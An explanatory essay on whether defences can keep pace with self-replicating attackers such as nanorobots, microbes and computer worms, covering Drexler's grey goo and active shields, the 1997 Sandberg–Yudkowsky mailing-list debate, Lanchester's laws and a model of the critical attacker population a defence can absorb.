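# Offence and defence against self-replicating attackers: when can defence keep pace?

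## What a self-replicating attacker is, and what it means to defend against one

A self-replicating agent is anything that makes working copies of itself from material or machines it finds. A bacterium makes copies from the nutrients around it. A computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine on its own, copies itself onto other people's computers. Engineers have imagined nanorobots, machines too small to see that would take the atoms for their copies from soil, plants or flesh, but nobody has built one. A self-replicating attacker can start as a single unit and build its force out of what it attacks, so a defender who would win easily on the first day may lose to the same attacker a week later.

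In the study of conflict, the offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending, often stated as a ratio of costs. When the attacker replicates itself, this ratio changes during the conflict, and the first thing to understand is how quickly it changes.

### Growth by doubling

The standard illustration comes from *Engines of Creation* (1986) by K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who popularised the word "nanotechnology". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes the passage at length. Drexler supposed a replicator of one billion atoms that puts a million atoms in place every second. It would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is roughly what a bacterium needs under good conditions. Because each copy would also build copies, the population would double 36 times in ten hours and pass 68 billion. If only the first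 machine built copies, it would make 36 in that time.

The table follows one such replicator further. The masses assume that all its atoms are carbon.

| Doublings | Units descended from one | Time at 1,000 seconds per doubling | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.8 hours | 20 trillionths of a gram |
| 20 | about 1 million | 5.6 hours | 21 billionths of a gram |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 11 hours | 0.02 grams |
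| 60 | about 1.15 quintillion (10¹⁸) | 17 hours | 23 kilograms |

After eleven hours there is a speck, and less than six hours later there is as much as a person can comfortably lift. The doubling time stays the same throughout, and exponential growth looks sudden only because the early doublings happen at sizes too small to notice.

A population that starts at N₀ and grows unopposed reaches N₀e^(rt) after time t, where r is the growth rate. Its doubling time is 0.69/r (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). Some calculations instead use the replication time τ, equal to 1/r, in which the population grows about 2.7-fold. For Drexler's machine, r is about 2.5 per hour, the doubling time is just under 17 minutes and τ is 24 minutes. The two times are easy to confuse, and using Drexler's doubling time of 1,000 seconds as τ overstates the growth rate by 44 per cent.

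The formula also assumes unlimited supplies. Drexler imagined his replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals, and he stated that it would need materials, energy and instructions. The chemicals would eventually run out. Real populations also grow more slowly as food, hosts or vulnerable computers become scarce, so the exponential describes the start of an attack much better than its end.

Counting infected hosts is usually more practical than counting microbes, so epidemiologists work with the reproduction number, R, the average number of new infections caused by one infected host. If R is 2, one case leads to two, those lead to four, and the tenth round of infection contains 1,024 cases. If R is 0.9, a hundred cases lead to ninety, then eighty-one, and the chain ends after about 900 further infections. A defender can therefore end an epidemic without blocking every transmission, provided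 the average stays below 1. R doesn't measure how fast an infection spreads, though. When R is 2, an infection that takes three days to pass from one host to the next doubles every three days, and one that takes a month doubles every month. An attacker grows in number if R is above 1, and the growth rate, r, determines how long the defender has to react.

### Spore, wave and front

A thousand attackers may be harmless or fatal, depending on the defenders they meet. A *spore* is a small, isolated group of attackers, far outnumbered by the defenders who can reach it. An example is a few hundred bacteria that enter a healthy body through a scratch and run into its white blood cells. Defenders on the other side of the world do not count, because they cannot reach the group.

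A *wave* is an attacking mass that matches or outnumbers the defenders it meets, as when a locust swarm lands on a single farm. The contrast between spore and wave goes back to a 1997 exchange, whose participants called the wave a "sea".

A *front* is the moving edge of an area the attacker occupies. For example, if an invasive beetle has taken over one valley and is starting to appear on the near slopes of the next, those slopes are the front.

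"Wave" describes the attackers' numbers relative to the defender, and "front" describes where they are, so either can occur without the other. The beetle's front may have only a few strays per hectare, which a modest crew could clear, so it isn't a wave. The locusts are a wave without a front, because they land on the whole farm at once and leave the farmer no line to hold. The same group of attackers can also change category. Bacteria that are a spore to a healthy body may be a wave to a patient with hardly any white blood cells.

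### What counts as a successful defence

Successful defence may mean that one protected individual survives, that a society survives with losses, or that someone eliminates the attacker. Defence can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. Someone in a sealed shelter with filtered air might outlast an epidemic that ruins the society outside. Influenza kills people every year, but societies survive it, even though no country has eliminated it. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, but it killed enormous numbers of people before it was eradicated.

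These aims also make different demands on the defender. Elimination requires finding every copy, because a single survivor with enough supplies to double twenty times becomes about a million. A society can survive without eliminating the attackers if it keeps their numbers and the damage within bounds, but it then has to maintain the defence indefinitely. An individual needs superiority only in one small place, such as a shelter, but needs it without interruption while the attacker holds the surroundings, along with a supply of food and air. A proof that a shelter would hold therefore does not show that the society around it would survive.

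### Grey goo and active shields

This subject grew out of a worry that Drexler raised in *Engines of Creation*. He described tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that could spread like blowing pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days, a scenario known as "grey goo". He warned that, unless people prepared for them, such replicators might well prove "too tough, small, and rapidly spreading to stop". Retellings tend to omit the condition about preparing.

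He proposed preparing with what he called active shields. These would be standing defences, meaning defenders built and in place before the attack begins, made up of small machines that hunt dangerous replicators much as white blood cells hunt microbes. The case for building them early is that a society that starts designing its defence after the first sighting has very little time left against something that doubles every quarter of an hour.

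Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, later put numbers on a worldwide attack in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*. He concluded, as Freitas and Merkle summarise it, that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. Bill Joy, the co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wanted researchers to give up such technologies, and thought a shield of this kind would itself be "outlandishly dangerous". Freitas and Merkle answered that attempts to stop the research would fail, and would slow down the responsible groups who might have built defences. Their claim that such attempts would fail is weakly supported. It rests mainly on a historical analogy, in which Britain passed an act against private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875 and German missiles fell on London decades later. By late 2003, Joy had moved some way towards their position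 and spoke of giving "the good guys a head start".

### The argument of 2004: factories without free-living replicators

Drexler had by then narrowed his own warning. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper called "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), a press release from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, gives the reasoning and the paper's abstract. Early proposals were modelled on living cells, so they featured small machines that each copied themselves. But the economic purpose of nanomachinery is to expand productive capacity quickly and cheaply, and that doesn't require free-living machines. Nanoscale tools can sit in fixed positions in a factory the size of a desktop appliance, which makes products, including tools for further factories. A tool taken out of the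 factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. The whole system would not need to move about, live off natural resources or mutate.

How far this is from grey goo becomes clear from a list by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce. A free-living replicator would have to combine five abilities in one tiny package:

- moving through the environment
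- a shell that keeps out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light
- a full set of blueprints, with a computer to read them
- a metabolism that breaks random chemicals down into feedstock
- fabrication, which turns the feedstock into new machines

The small fabricators in a factory would have only the last. Someone would have to engineer the other four on purpose, and Phoenix and Drexler thought this would be very difficult and that there was little incentive to do it. They still wanted a ban on building such machines, but thought weapons made with the new factories were the more serious danger. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler called the scenario an "obsolete distraction", though he granted that physical law does not forbid it.

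This is a good argument that grey goo won't arise by accident, but a weaker one that nobody will build it maliciously. Freitas and Merkle objected at the time that people might still build something undesirable, inefficient and unnecessary, just as some release computer viruses for no gain. An essay in Communications of the ACM, written in reply to Joy, used the same example as reassurance: viruses had appeared, an "immune system" of protective software had developed in response, and the damage remained a small fraction of the benefit of having computers. Computer viruses are evidence both that people will release replicators without a commercial motive and that defenders can sometimes contain them. The comparison fails on difficulty, because in 2004 a bored student could release a virus but nobody could build a replicating nanorobot. That difficulty, more than the lack of incentive, has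 kept the grey goo scenario hypothetical.

### Where the technology stands

Replicating nanorobots still do not exist in 2026, and neither does the desktop factory. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which advocates the desktop factory, describes it as a proposed system in *What is a Nanofactory?*. Both would depend on mechanosynthesis, which means building structures by mechanically moving atoms or molecular fragments into place so that they bond. In January 2025, Randall's *Digital atomic-scale fabrication* still discussed three-dimensional mechanosynthesis in the future tense.

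Experiments have since begun. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, introduced the method, in which a flat piece of silicon passes over tall molecules standing on a surface, and each molecule serves as both probe and tool. In the usual microscope, a sharp metal tip passes over a flat surface. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used such molecules to deposit pairs of carbon atoms on silicon and to remove single silicon atoms. Their first tool delivered its carbon in 107 of 197 attempts. A redesigned tool, with shorter legs and one germanium atom replaced by carbon, removed silicon in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 kelvin (−269 °C) and in 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin (−196 °C). They used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence to form an L-shaped gap.

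This is real progress on whether mechanical positioning can control such reactions at all, which chemists once disputed, but it is very far from a replicator. Drexler's machine had a billion atoms and worked unattended at a million atoms a second. An unbroken run of 163 successes is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2 per cent, at which a sequence of a thousand steps would almost never finish without an error. The work also takes place in ultra-high vacuum, and every author has worked for CBN Nano Technologies, which hopes to sell the technique and keeps the underlying data private. Even Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a friendly commentary from a cryonics newsletter whose readers hope for molecular repair machines, denies that the experiments amount to a molecular assembler. It gives four atoms as the longest carbon structure so far, and lists reloadable tools, automation and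 parallel operation as still missing.

Other small machines also lack abilities that a self-replicating attacker would need. The micro- and nanorobots in Chandrashekar's *Shape-Shifting Nanorobots Assemble Into Chains, Ribbons, and Swarms on Demand* (2026) are steered by magnets and propelled by light, and they carry no power source of their own. Most DNA robots are proofs of concept, and many are static, according to SciTechDaily's *DNA Robots Are Coming*. Automation is reaching the molecular scale. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports on an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that can manipulate individual molecules. In a NASA workshop report, *Emerging Technologies for Astrophysics Missions* (2026), Neil Gershenfeld of MIT lists "self-reproducing robots" among his current projects, alongside robots that assemble large structures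 from ready-made blocks and so, unlike robots that forage, depend on a supply of those blocks.

Evidence about defence therefore has to come from existing replicators: bacteria and viruses inside a body, epidemics in a population, insect pests spreading over land, and programs that copy themselves across computer networks.

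## The argument of 1997: a single spore can be destroyed, a surrounding mass cannot

In August 1997, members of the Extropians mailing list were discussing "goo prophylaxis", their name for protection against destructive nanorobots. The list was an internet forum for people who hoped that technology would free humans from limits such as ageing. Anders Sandberg, who was studying computational neuroscience in Stockholm, thought that a well-designed defence could win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 17 and later known for his warnings about AI, came to think that such a defence could beat a small attack but would lose to a large one. Nobody had a nanorobot to test, so both men reasoned from physics, biology and analogy.

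### Sandberg's design

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the London School of Economics, had raised a doubt about Drexler's active shields. If the shield is a wall, an attacker may be able to blow a hole in it more cheaply than the defender can rebuild it, and the interior then lies open. Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, replied that animals have the same problem, and that they have a skin on the outside and an immune system throughout the inside. Four days later Sandberg sketched a design along these lines, which could protect a city, a factory or an altered human body, and asked the list to find the holes in it. It had these parts:

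- an outer skin of an inert material such as diamond, with sensors behind it that register any attempt to break through, so that the defenders can seal the region around the breach
- similar walls inside, which divide the city into compartments
- patrolling devices that compare the surface markings of each part of the city with a secret list of permitted types, and now and then take a part to pieces to check its contents
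- other devices that watch for unusual activity
- a way to destroy an infected compartment, or to throw it out of the city

Factories deep in the interior would build the patrols, which could be fairly simple because they would not have to replicate. Sandberg had proposed something similar in February, called "bone marrow units".

Within a day Mark Grant, another member of the list, pointed out in *Re: Goo prophylaxis* (1997) that an attacker could get past the patrols by copying the markings of a permitted part. He added that the attacker has the same weakness, because its machines must recognise one another to avoid taking each other apart. A defender who learns how they do this can imitate the signal.

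Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, replied to the design line by line. He granted that digital signatures might make the patrols almost impossible to fool, and he conceded perfect detection for the sake of argument. He objected to Sandberg's assumption that defenders who find an infection can destroy it. Granting perfect detection is a large concession, since finding an attacker in time may be the hardest part of defence, but it limits the rest of the argument to whether defenders can destroy what they find.

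Sandberg then admitted that he had been too defensive, because slowing the attacker down does not defeat it. In a reply that Yudkowsky quoted on 28 August, Sandberg added two weapons named after parts of the immune system. "Antibodies" would be very simple devices that stick to one type of attacker and clump its machines together. "Macrophages" would take that type apart. Sandberg expected the defenders to make these faster than the attacker could copy itself, because the attacker must also break through walls and protect itself, while antibodies are simply made on a production line.

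Yudkowsky asked why the attacker couldn't make antibodies too. If it held even a cubic millimetre, it could keep its reproducing machines in the middle and surround them with fighters, as the city does. This is a good reply for an attacker with a secure interior, but a handful of machines that have just landed in a defended city have no interior and no factory, so the production advantage Sandberg described still holds against them.

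The two men were also designing against different attackers. Sandberg wanted a system strong enough to stop grey goo, and he complained that for any shield he proposed, someone could invoke a bigger disaster. Yudkowsky was worried about "black goo", built deliberately as a weapon, and he insisted that the city must withstand nuclear weapons because an enemy would use them. He and Sandberg hardly disagreed about accidental grey goo, which Yudkowsky called a relatively mild danger in *NANO: Lessons learned* (1997) because it could not threaten a prepared opponent.

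### Whether destroying is easier than creating

Yudkowsky started from the premise that it is easier to destroy than to create. As evidence, he cited the human immune system in a message of 25 August. It learns, remembers and breeds new defenders, and is far more sophisticated than any virus, yet people still fall ill. He thought the only reason viruses had not killed everyone was that killing the host is a bad strategy for a virus. He also thought that a virus as sophisticated as the immune system would win almost at once.

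Sandberg answered that viruses do not move through the body nearly so easily, and that about a kilogram of a normally built man consists of immune cells. He also wanted numbers. As an example, he estimated that nanorobots gathering the uranium for one bomb from ordinary rock would have to process about 7,000 tonnes of it, and guessed that this would take a week. The concentrations he gave actually imply about 700,000 tonnes, a hundred times more, which considerably strengthens his general point that materials and energy limit an attacker. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can make quantitative comparisons between systems that do not exist, which is a fair objection but also leaves little support for his own confidence.

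Even if the premise is true, it doesn't favour the attacker in particular, because the attacker is also a complicated structure that a defender can destroy. Sandberg made this point, and Yudkowsky agreed that destruction is easy for a defender who finds a spore, because the defender can trap it in something solid and heat it to a few thousand degrees without caring about conditions inside the trap.

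Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, argued that a replicator can't devote itself to destruction alone, because it also has to preserve itself and reproduce (Finney 1997, *Re: Goo prophylaxis*). He expected shifting "war zones" between fairly stable regions. Bostrom objected that someone could build machines designed solely for destruction (Bostrom 1997, *Re: Goo prophylaxis*). He also doubted that Finney's regions would be stable, though he admitted that he had no short explanation why. Damien Sullivan, posting as The Low Golden Willow, replied to the point about the machines: "In that case you won't have very many of them" (Sullivan 1997, *Re: Goo prophylaxis*). Someone could still manufacture them in a factory, but they would not make copies of themselves from what they attack.

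The ease of destruction does not decide who wins. According to Yudkowsky, easy destruction means that "both parties lose equal amounts of resources until only one is left". If he was right, the side that starts with more resources wins.

### Destruction by induction

Yudkowsky argued that an attacker can always destroy one cell of the city, meaning one compartment or subsystem. The city is then slightly smaller, and the attacker can repeat the step until the whole city is destroyed. He called this "destruction by induction", after the mathematical method of proving that something holds for one case, and that whenever it holds for one case it also holds for the next.

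Sandberg's compartments seemed to make matters worse. If the defenders burn every compartment the attacker enters, the attacker can make them demolish the city just by continuing to enter compartments.

Yudkowsky himself thought the city might survive if its cells were unbreakable or if it grew faster than the attacker destroyed it. He had little hope for unbreakable cells, because he thought explosives could breach any rigid shell, and the only exceptions he imagined were materials from speculative physics. He was more interested in growth. A battle leaves a zone of loose material between the two sides, and both try to grab it. If the attacker uses more material on each strike than the city loses, the city can end up larger. He called quick expansion into such zones the only really hopeful strategic consideration for the defence.

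A city can rebuild faster than attacks destroy it if it is large enough. Suppose the city is a ball of radius R, that attacks strip a depth s from its whole surface each day, and that the city can rebuild a fraction p of its volume each day. The daily loss is 4πR²s and the daily gain is (4/3)πR³p, so the city grows if R is greater than 3s/p. If attacks remove one metre a day and the city can rebuild 1 per cent of itself, the radius must exceed 300 metres. A smaller city shrinks and replaces a smaller share of its losses each day. The induction fails for a larger city, because the city grows and the attacker faces a stronger target each day. This assumes that the city has the resources to rebuild, which a siege may cut off.

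Sandberg also suggested that the city could accept losing a few cells if that removed the threat. The defenders could turn the compartments around an infection into solid diamond, a "scar" that the trapped attackers would not have the energy to get through. Yudkowsky replied that if such a barrier existed, the city would already have used it as its outer wall. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a working city needs passages for materials, energy and people and so cannot be solid throughout, but it can permanently fill in one small area once it knows where the attackers are. The scar does depend on the attackers being few and cut off from outside help. Sandberg acknowledged this when he said that the infection would need outside support, which the defenders could break.

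Yudkowsky's confidence also shifted. On 28 August he accepted that a city with layered defences might survive a nuclear strike, rebuild the lost layer before more attackers arrived, and perhaps gain more than it lost. The next day, Bostrom asked him whether he still trusted destruction by induction. In his list of conclusions on 3 September, Yudkowsky wrote that a surrounded city would gain no ground and would "probably" be eliminated.

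### The siege of a surrounded city

The case against the city ultimately depends on the attackers having more material. In his message of 28 August, Yudkowsky judged the two sides about evenly matched in tactics, since both could use explosives and collect the debris. He gave the attackers a small advantage because they are all alike and can replace losses by mixing, whereas the city has a structure to rebuild and people to keep alive. He then assumed that both sides had plenty of power, but that the attackers had unlimited material and the city had a limited stock. In the earlier message, he had noted that attackers could also cut off the city's sunlight.

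Yudkowsky imagined a tactic in which a large explosion mixes the city's outer defenders with the mass around them. Because the attackers are far more numerous, most of the city ends up with attackers next to it, and the scattered defenders are as isolated and outnumbered as spores. Bostrom, who agreed with most of the argument, said the idea that a blast would push the city into the surrounding mass "would seem like fantasy". Yudkowsky also admitted that his picture of such battles came partly from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by fixed rules, in which a single particle can wreck an enormous pattern. Game of Life patterns generally have no means of repair, and Yudkowsky granted that molecules are far more robust.

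By September he had reduced this to a general rule that the "sea" beats the "island" it surrounds, whether the island is a hostile spore or a city. When Bostrom proposed a version that required only "a certain minimum technology level on both sides", Yudkowsky inserted the words "but equal", so that both sides had to have the same level.

In a message of 4 September, Sullivan complained that anyone can force any result by adjusting the technology on either side. He also thought the nature of the island matters, because a city, unlike a spore among white blood cells, can defeat a first wave and use the remains to become stronger. Bostrom retreated to the claim that an island cannot defend itself in the long run, because the sea would eventually reach the necessary level of technology. This baffled Sullivan, since the sea was supposed to be mindless. Even if one laboratory were behind it, many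 cities full of intelligent people would be working on the other side, and they might need only concrete moats and water hoses to hold out while they developed something better. He added that the first nanorobots would probably be nearly pure carbon, so people could burn them.

Grant gave the best counterexample. He wrote on 6 September that a man dropped into a sea of dangerous bacteria will die, but that in a sealed suit he will survive until his energy runs out. If the suit can draw energy and raw materials from the bacteria, he will survive until it malfunctions. Living things have also lived surrounded by microbes for billions of years.

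Sullivan and Grant refuted the claim that a surrounded defender always loses by showing that one with better technology can survive. Their example doesn't refute the claim about equals, because bacteria can't come close to matching the suit, and no engineer is helping them by studying it for weak points. Yudkowsky had a reasonable case that a surrounded defender with only equal technology can't survive if it also has no way to replace what it loses.

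### A visible mass, and defences everywhere

Sandberg thought that a sea of goo was in one respect easier to deal with than a hidden infection, because everyone could see it. People would have time to study it and use all their resources against it, in addition to their automatic defences. Once they understood it, they could manufacture antibodies in bulk.

He had made a similar argument on 23 August, before Yudkowsky drew the contrast with a sea. He argued that if a badly programmed dishwashing nanorobot began turning all organic life into copies of itself, some groups would shut themselves in underground bases and work on a weapon, perhaps a predator designed to eat the nanorobots. He accepted that very many people would die first, so he was describing the survival of a few groups rather than of a society. Yudkowsky replied that the battle might move too fast for human intelligence to act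 at all. Which of them is right depends on the attacker's doubling time.

The two came closer to agreeing on where defences should be placed. Sandberg wrote that an immune system is weaker alone than in a world where such systems are common, and that the ultimate defence would have them everywhere, protecting "the himalayas, squirrels and grass" as well as people. Yudkowsky wanted defences in the air, the water and even the Earth's molten core, because otherwise the attacker could gain a foothold.

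Sandberg thought universal coverage was best, while Yudkowsky thought it was necessary. When Bostrom tried to write up a consensus that an immune system had to be global to work, Sandberg disagreed. He argued that local systems would still protect whatever was inside them, and that the world might end up with "islands" or "nations" of different ones. Carl Feynman (1997), in *Re: Goo prophylaxis:consensus*, suggested that several overlapping systems would do, provided no large area went unsupervised, and Bostrom revised his text to allow for this. Sullivan pointed out that no global immune system protects life against flesh-eating bacteria. He expected most of the world to have some protection in practice, because living things carry their immune systems with them wherever they spread. He also did not think that mindless goo on a tenth of the planet's surface would be an irreversible disaster.

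### Never let it become a sea

Yudkowsky concluded, "At all costs, the goo can *never* be allowed to become a sea." While the attackers are spores, defenders can sustain one-for-one losses. He wanted defenders on every massive object in the solar system except a few asteroids, which people would keep free of nanotechnology as refuges.

Yudkowsky also proposed moving people away from the material that an attacker could turn into a surrounding mass. In *NANO: Directive of Evacuation* (1997), he wanted nanotechnology kept secret until everyone who wished to leave the Earth had left. In the plan described in *NANO: Space phase* (1997), a single inventor would disable the world's nuclear weapons, turn each city into a space colony, and place the colonies in orbit around the Sun, at least 10 million miles from any planet and 100,000 miles from one another. Only then would the inventor release the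 technology. An attacker in one colony would have no planet to consume, so it could reach the other colonies only in small groups, as spores.

Sandberg granted that space was the only "really proven" defence, although nobody had proved it. He liked the plan but thought it "awfully altruistic" of whoever held the technology to build homes in space for everyone else before sharing it. Peter McCluskey (1997), in *Re: NANO: Directive of Evacuation*, compared the plan with American hopes in the late 1940s of keeping nuclear weapons technology from the Soviet Union. Bostrom did not believe that anyone would launch large parts of the Earth into orbit, and asked how a colony would defeat a missile that explodes when defenders touch it. Yudkowsky listed further drawbacks: a colony might wipe out a thousand others in a first strike with ordinary weapons, the evacuation would need some dictatorial powers,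 colonies might destroy themselves through foolish experiments, and one inventor could hardly do all the work.

This plan is hopeless, but the reasoning behind it is better and also applies on Earth. A defender gains by keeping attackers away from material they could convert and by making them cross gaps in small numbers.

### Lanchester's laws

The debaters argued about numbers without a formula for how numbers affect the outcome of a fight. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, had proposed two such formulas during the First World War. Let D and A be the numbers of defenders and attackers, and let β and α be the effectiveness of one defender and one attacker, meaning the rate at which each disables opponents.

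Lanchester's square law applies when every fighter can reach the enemy, as with riflemen on an open field. A attackers then destroy αA defenders per minute, and D defenders destroy βD attackers. The quantity βD² − αA² therefore stays constant during the battle, and the side with the larger term wins. A force's strength grows with the square of its numbers because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

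The linear law applies when fighters can only meet one against one, as in a narrow pass, or when they fire blindly into an area. Each side's losses are then proportional to A × D, and βD − αA stays constant. The ratio of one side's losses to the other's is therefore fixed, however many fighters each side has.

| 1,000 defenders against | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attackers, all fighters equal | Defenders win, about 995 left | Defenders win, 900 left |
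| 10,000 attackers, all fighters equal | Attackers win, about 9,950 left | Attackers win, 9,000 left |
| 10,000 attackers: effectiveness each defender needs to win | More than 100 times an attacker's | More than 10 times an attacker's |

The figure of 995 is the square root of 1,000² − 100². If fighters on both sides are equally effective, both laws support Yudkowsky's contrast: the defenders destroy the spore with few losses, but the wave destroys them with few losses of its own. His remark that both sides lose equal amounts describes the linear law, under which a besieged city fares better than under the square law.

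The linear law also fits a siege fought at close quarters. Most attackers in a surrounding mass are behind others and cannot reach the wall, so they serve as a reserve. Long-range explosives would let more of them fight at once and bring the battle closer to the square law again, which is one reason the argument about explosives mattered so much.

Sandberg's compartments look more useful under the square law than they did in the debate. Suppose all fighters are equal, but walls force the 10,000 attackers to arrive in 100 separate groups of 100, and all the surviving defenders can meet each group. Each group reduces D² by 100², or 10,000, so 100 groups reduce it from its starting value of 1,000,000 to zero, and the battle is a draw. If the walls split the attackers into 200 groups of 50, the defenders win with about 707 left. While the walls hold, dividing the attackers can therefore replace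 a hundredfold advantage in effectiveness.

However, walls can't save a city from an enemy with unlimited material. Under either law, if A has no upper limit, a city that cannot replace its losses must eventually fall, whatever the fixed value of β. This is destruction by induction again. The remedy that Yudkowsky and Sullivan identified, rebuilding from the wreckage, has no term in Lanchester's equations.

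They also have no term for surprise. Both laws assume that the two sides start fighting at the same moment, but a hidden attacker may destroy many defenders before anyone responds, and defenders cannot shoot at a spore they haven't found. The figure of 995 survivors depends on the perfect detection that Yudkowsky conceded. The laws account for terrain only through the choice between them, although walls, distance and supply lines can change during a battle.

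The most serious omission for this subject is replication. Under the square law, 1,000 defenders can beat 100 attackers even if each defender is little more than a hundredth as effective as an attacker. Seven doublings, which take just under two hours at the doubling time of Drexler's imagined replicator, turn those 100 attackers into 12,800. To win, each defender must then be about 164 times as effective as an attacker. Between the single spore and the surrounding mass, there must be a critical size at which the defenders destroy attackers exactly as fast as new ones appear.

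## How many attackers a defence can absorb before it is outgrown

A given defence eliminates the attackers if there are fewer than a critical number of them, and they outgrow it if there are more. That number depends on how fast the attackers multiply, how fast the defenders find them, and how long a defender takes to disable one.

### Growth against destruction

Suppose that N attackers face D defenders. Left alone, the attackers increase by rN per hour, where r is their growth rate. Their losses depend on how the defenders divide their time between searching for attackers and disabling the ones they find. A defender that only searches finds aN attackers per hour, where a is the search rate per attacker present. The handling time, h, is how long a defender needs to disable one attacker.

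If a defender disables K attackers in an hour, it spends hK of that hour handling them and has 1 − hK left for searching. It therefore finds K = aN(1 − hK), which rearranges to K = aN/(1 + ahN). With D defenders at work, the number of attackers changes at the rate

dN/dt = rN − aDN/(1 + ahN)

When attackers are rare, ahN is close to zero, so the defenders spend nearly all their time searching and disable about aDN attackers per hour. As attackers become abundant, a defender finds the next one immediately but still cannot disable more than 1/h per hour, so the defenders' total levels off at D/h. The number of new attackers per hour keeps rising in proportion to N. Ecologists use the same expression for predators, which also need time to catch and eat each prey animal.

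The following figures are invented for illustration. Let r be 1 per hour, so that unopposed attackers double every 42 minutes, and let the handling time be 0.1 hour, or six minutes. Let the search rate be 0.00001 per hour, so that a single defender would take an average of 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years, to find a particular attacker. A million defenders searching together would take an average of six minutes.

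| Attackers present | New attackers per hour | Attackers disabled per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 5 million |
| 9 million | 9 million | 9 million |
| 20 million | 20 million | about 9.5 million |
| 100 million | 100 million | about 9.9 million |

The critical size here is 9 million.

### Too few to search, or too slow to cope

A thinly spread defence fails even against a single spore. With 50,000 defenders instead of a million, an attacker survives for two hours on average before a defender finds it, long enough to make an average of two copies. Even if the defenders win every encounter, they can still lose because they arrive too late. A small group of attackers grows at the rate r − aD, so the defenders can shrink it only if aD is greater than r. In the example, this takes more than 100,000 defenders.

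If aD is greater than r, the defenders eliminate any small group, but a large one can still overwhelm them. To find the critical size, N*, set the new attackers equal to the disabled ones and divide by N. This gives r = aD/(1 + ahN), and therefore

N* = (aD/r − 1)/(ah)

In the example, aD/r is 10 and ah is one millionth, so N* is 9 million. If a million defenders start when there are 8.1 million attackers, they eliminate all the attackers in a little over four hours. If they start when there are 9.9 million, the attackers still double in the next 2.7 hours. An unopposed population grows from 8.1 million to 9.9 million in 12 minutes.

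These defenders can beat a force almost nine times as large as their own, because they can disable an attacker much faster than it can copy itself. But any fixed number of defenders will still lose to a large enough wave.

### Freitas's holding condition

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, stated a similar rule for nanorobots. Defenders that do not replicate can hold a population of replicating attackers constant if

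mass of defenders ≥ (t_destroy/τ) × mass of attackers

Here τ is the replication time, 1/r, and t_destroy is the time one defender takes to find an attacker and permanently disable it. If attackers and defenders weigh the same, the rule also applies to their numbers.

Freitas gave no derivation, but the rule follows from the equation above. When aD/r is large, subtracting 1 from it makes little difference, so N* is roughly D/(rh), or Dτ/h. Holding N attackers then takes at least (h/τ) × N defenders. In the example, h/τ is 0.1, so a million defenders should hold 10 million attackers. The full equation gives 9 million because it includes the time defenders spend searching. With 9 million attackers present, a free defender takes 40 seconds to find one. If t_destroy includes those 40 seconds, making it 6 minutes 40 seconds, Freitas's rule also gives exactly 9 million.

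The rule is easy to misuse, because t_destroy is not constant. When only 100 attackers remain, a defender in the example searches for 1,000 hours on average before it meets one. Someone who still put t_destroy at six minutes would conclude that ten defenders were enough. The full equation can be rearranged to give the number of defenders that just holds N attackers:

D = r/a + rhN

In the example, the defence needs 100,000 defenders to find the attackers in time, plus one more for every ten attackers present. Holding 100 attackers in check therefore takes 100,010 defenders. The number needed for searching does not fall as the attackers become rarer, which is one reason why eliminating the last few takes so many defenders.

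Freitas expected t_destroy to be much shorter than τ in most cases, because disabling a complicated machine usually takes fewer resources than building one, as when a small missile sinks a large ship. Yudkowsky had argued from the same premise that attackers would win. Freitas thought it favoured the defender, but only while the attackers are still multiplying. Once they stop copying themselves and only destroy, they benefit from it too.

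### What a delay costs

If a million defenders were hunting from the moment of release, a lone attacker in the example would rarely survive long enough to be a threat. The critical size matters when the defenders start late, because nobody has noticed the attack or because they have to travel. The longest delay the defence can tolerate is the time unopposed attackers take to grow from N₀ to N*, which is (1/r) × ln(N*/N₀), where ln is the natural logarithm. For a single attacker in the example, this is 16 hours.

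| Change to the example | Critical size | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 million | 16.0 hours |
| Twice the search rate | 9.5 million | 16.1 hours |
| Half the handling time | 18 million | 16.7 hours |
| Twice as many defenders | 19 million | 16.8 hours |
| Ten times as many defenders | 99 million | 18.4 hours |
| Half the growth rate | 19 million | 33.5 hours |

Doubling the number of defenders slightly more than doubles the critical size, but the attackers reach the new size in about 45 more minutes. Halving the attackers' growth rate raises the critical size by the same amount and also doubles the time they take to grow by any given factor, so it more than doubles the tolerable delay. Raising the tolerable delay from 16 hours to 32 by adding defenders alone would take about 8 trillion defenders, 8 million times as many as before. The tolerable delay increases only logarithmically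 with the number of defenders, but it is inversely proportional to the growth rate.

Slowing an attacker down can help a defence that will arrive late far more than reinforcements would, even though, as Sandberg conceded in 1997, it does not defeat the attacker. Refrigeration, similarly, keeps food safe for days longer without killing most of the bacteria in it.

The delay starts when the attackers are released, so it includes the time before they are detected. If the sensors in the example detect nothing until there are a million attackers, 13.8 of the 16 hours have already passed, and the defenders have 2.2 hours left to respond.

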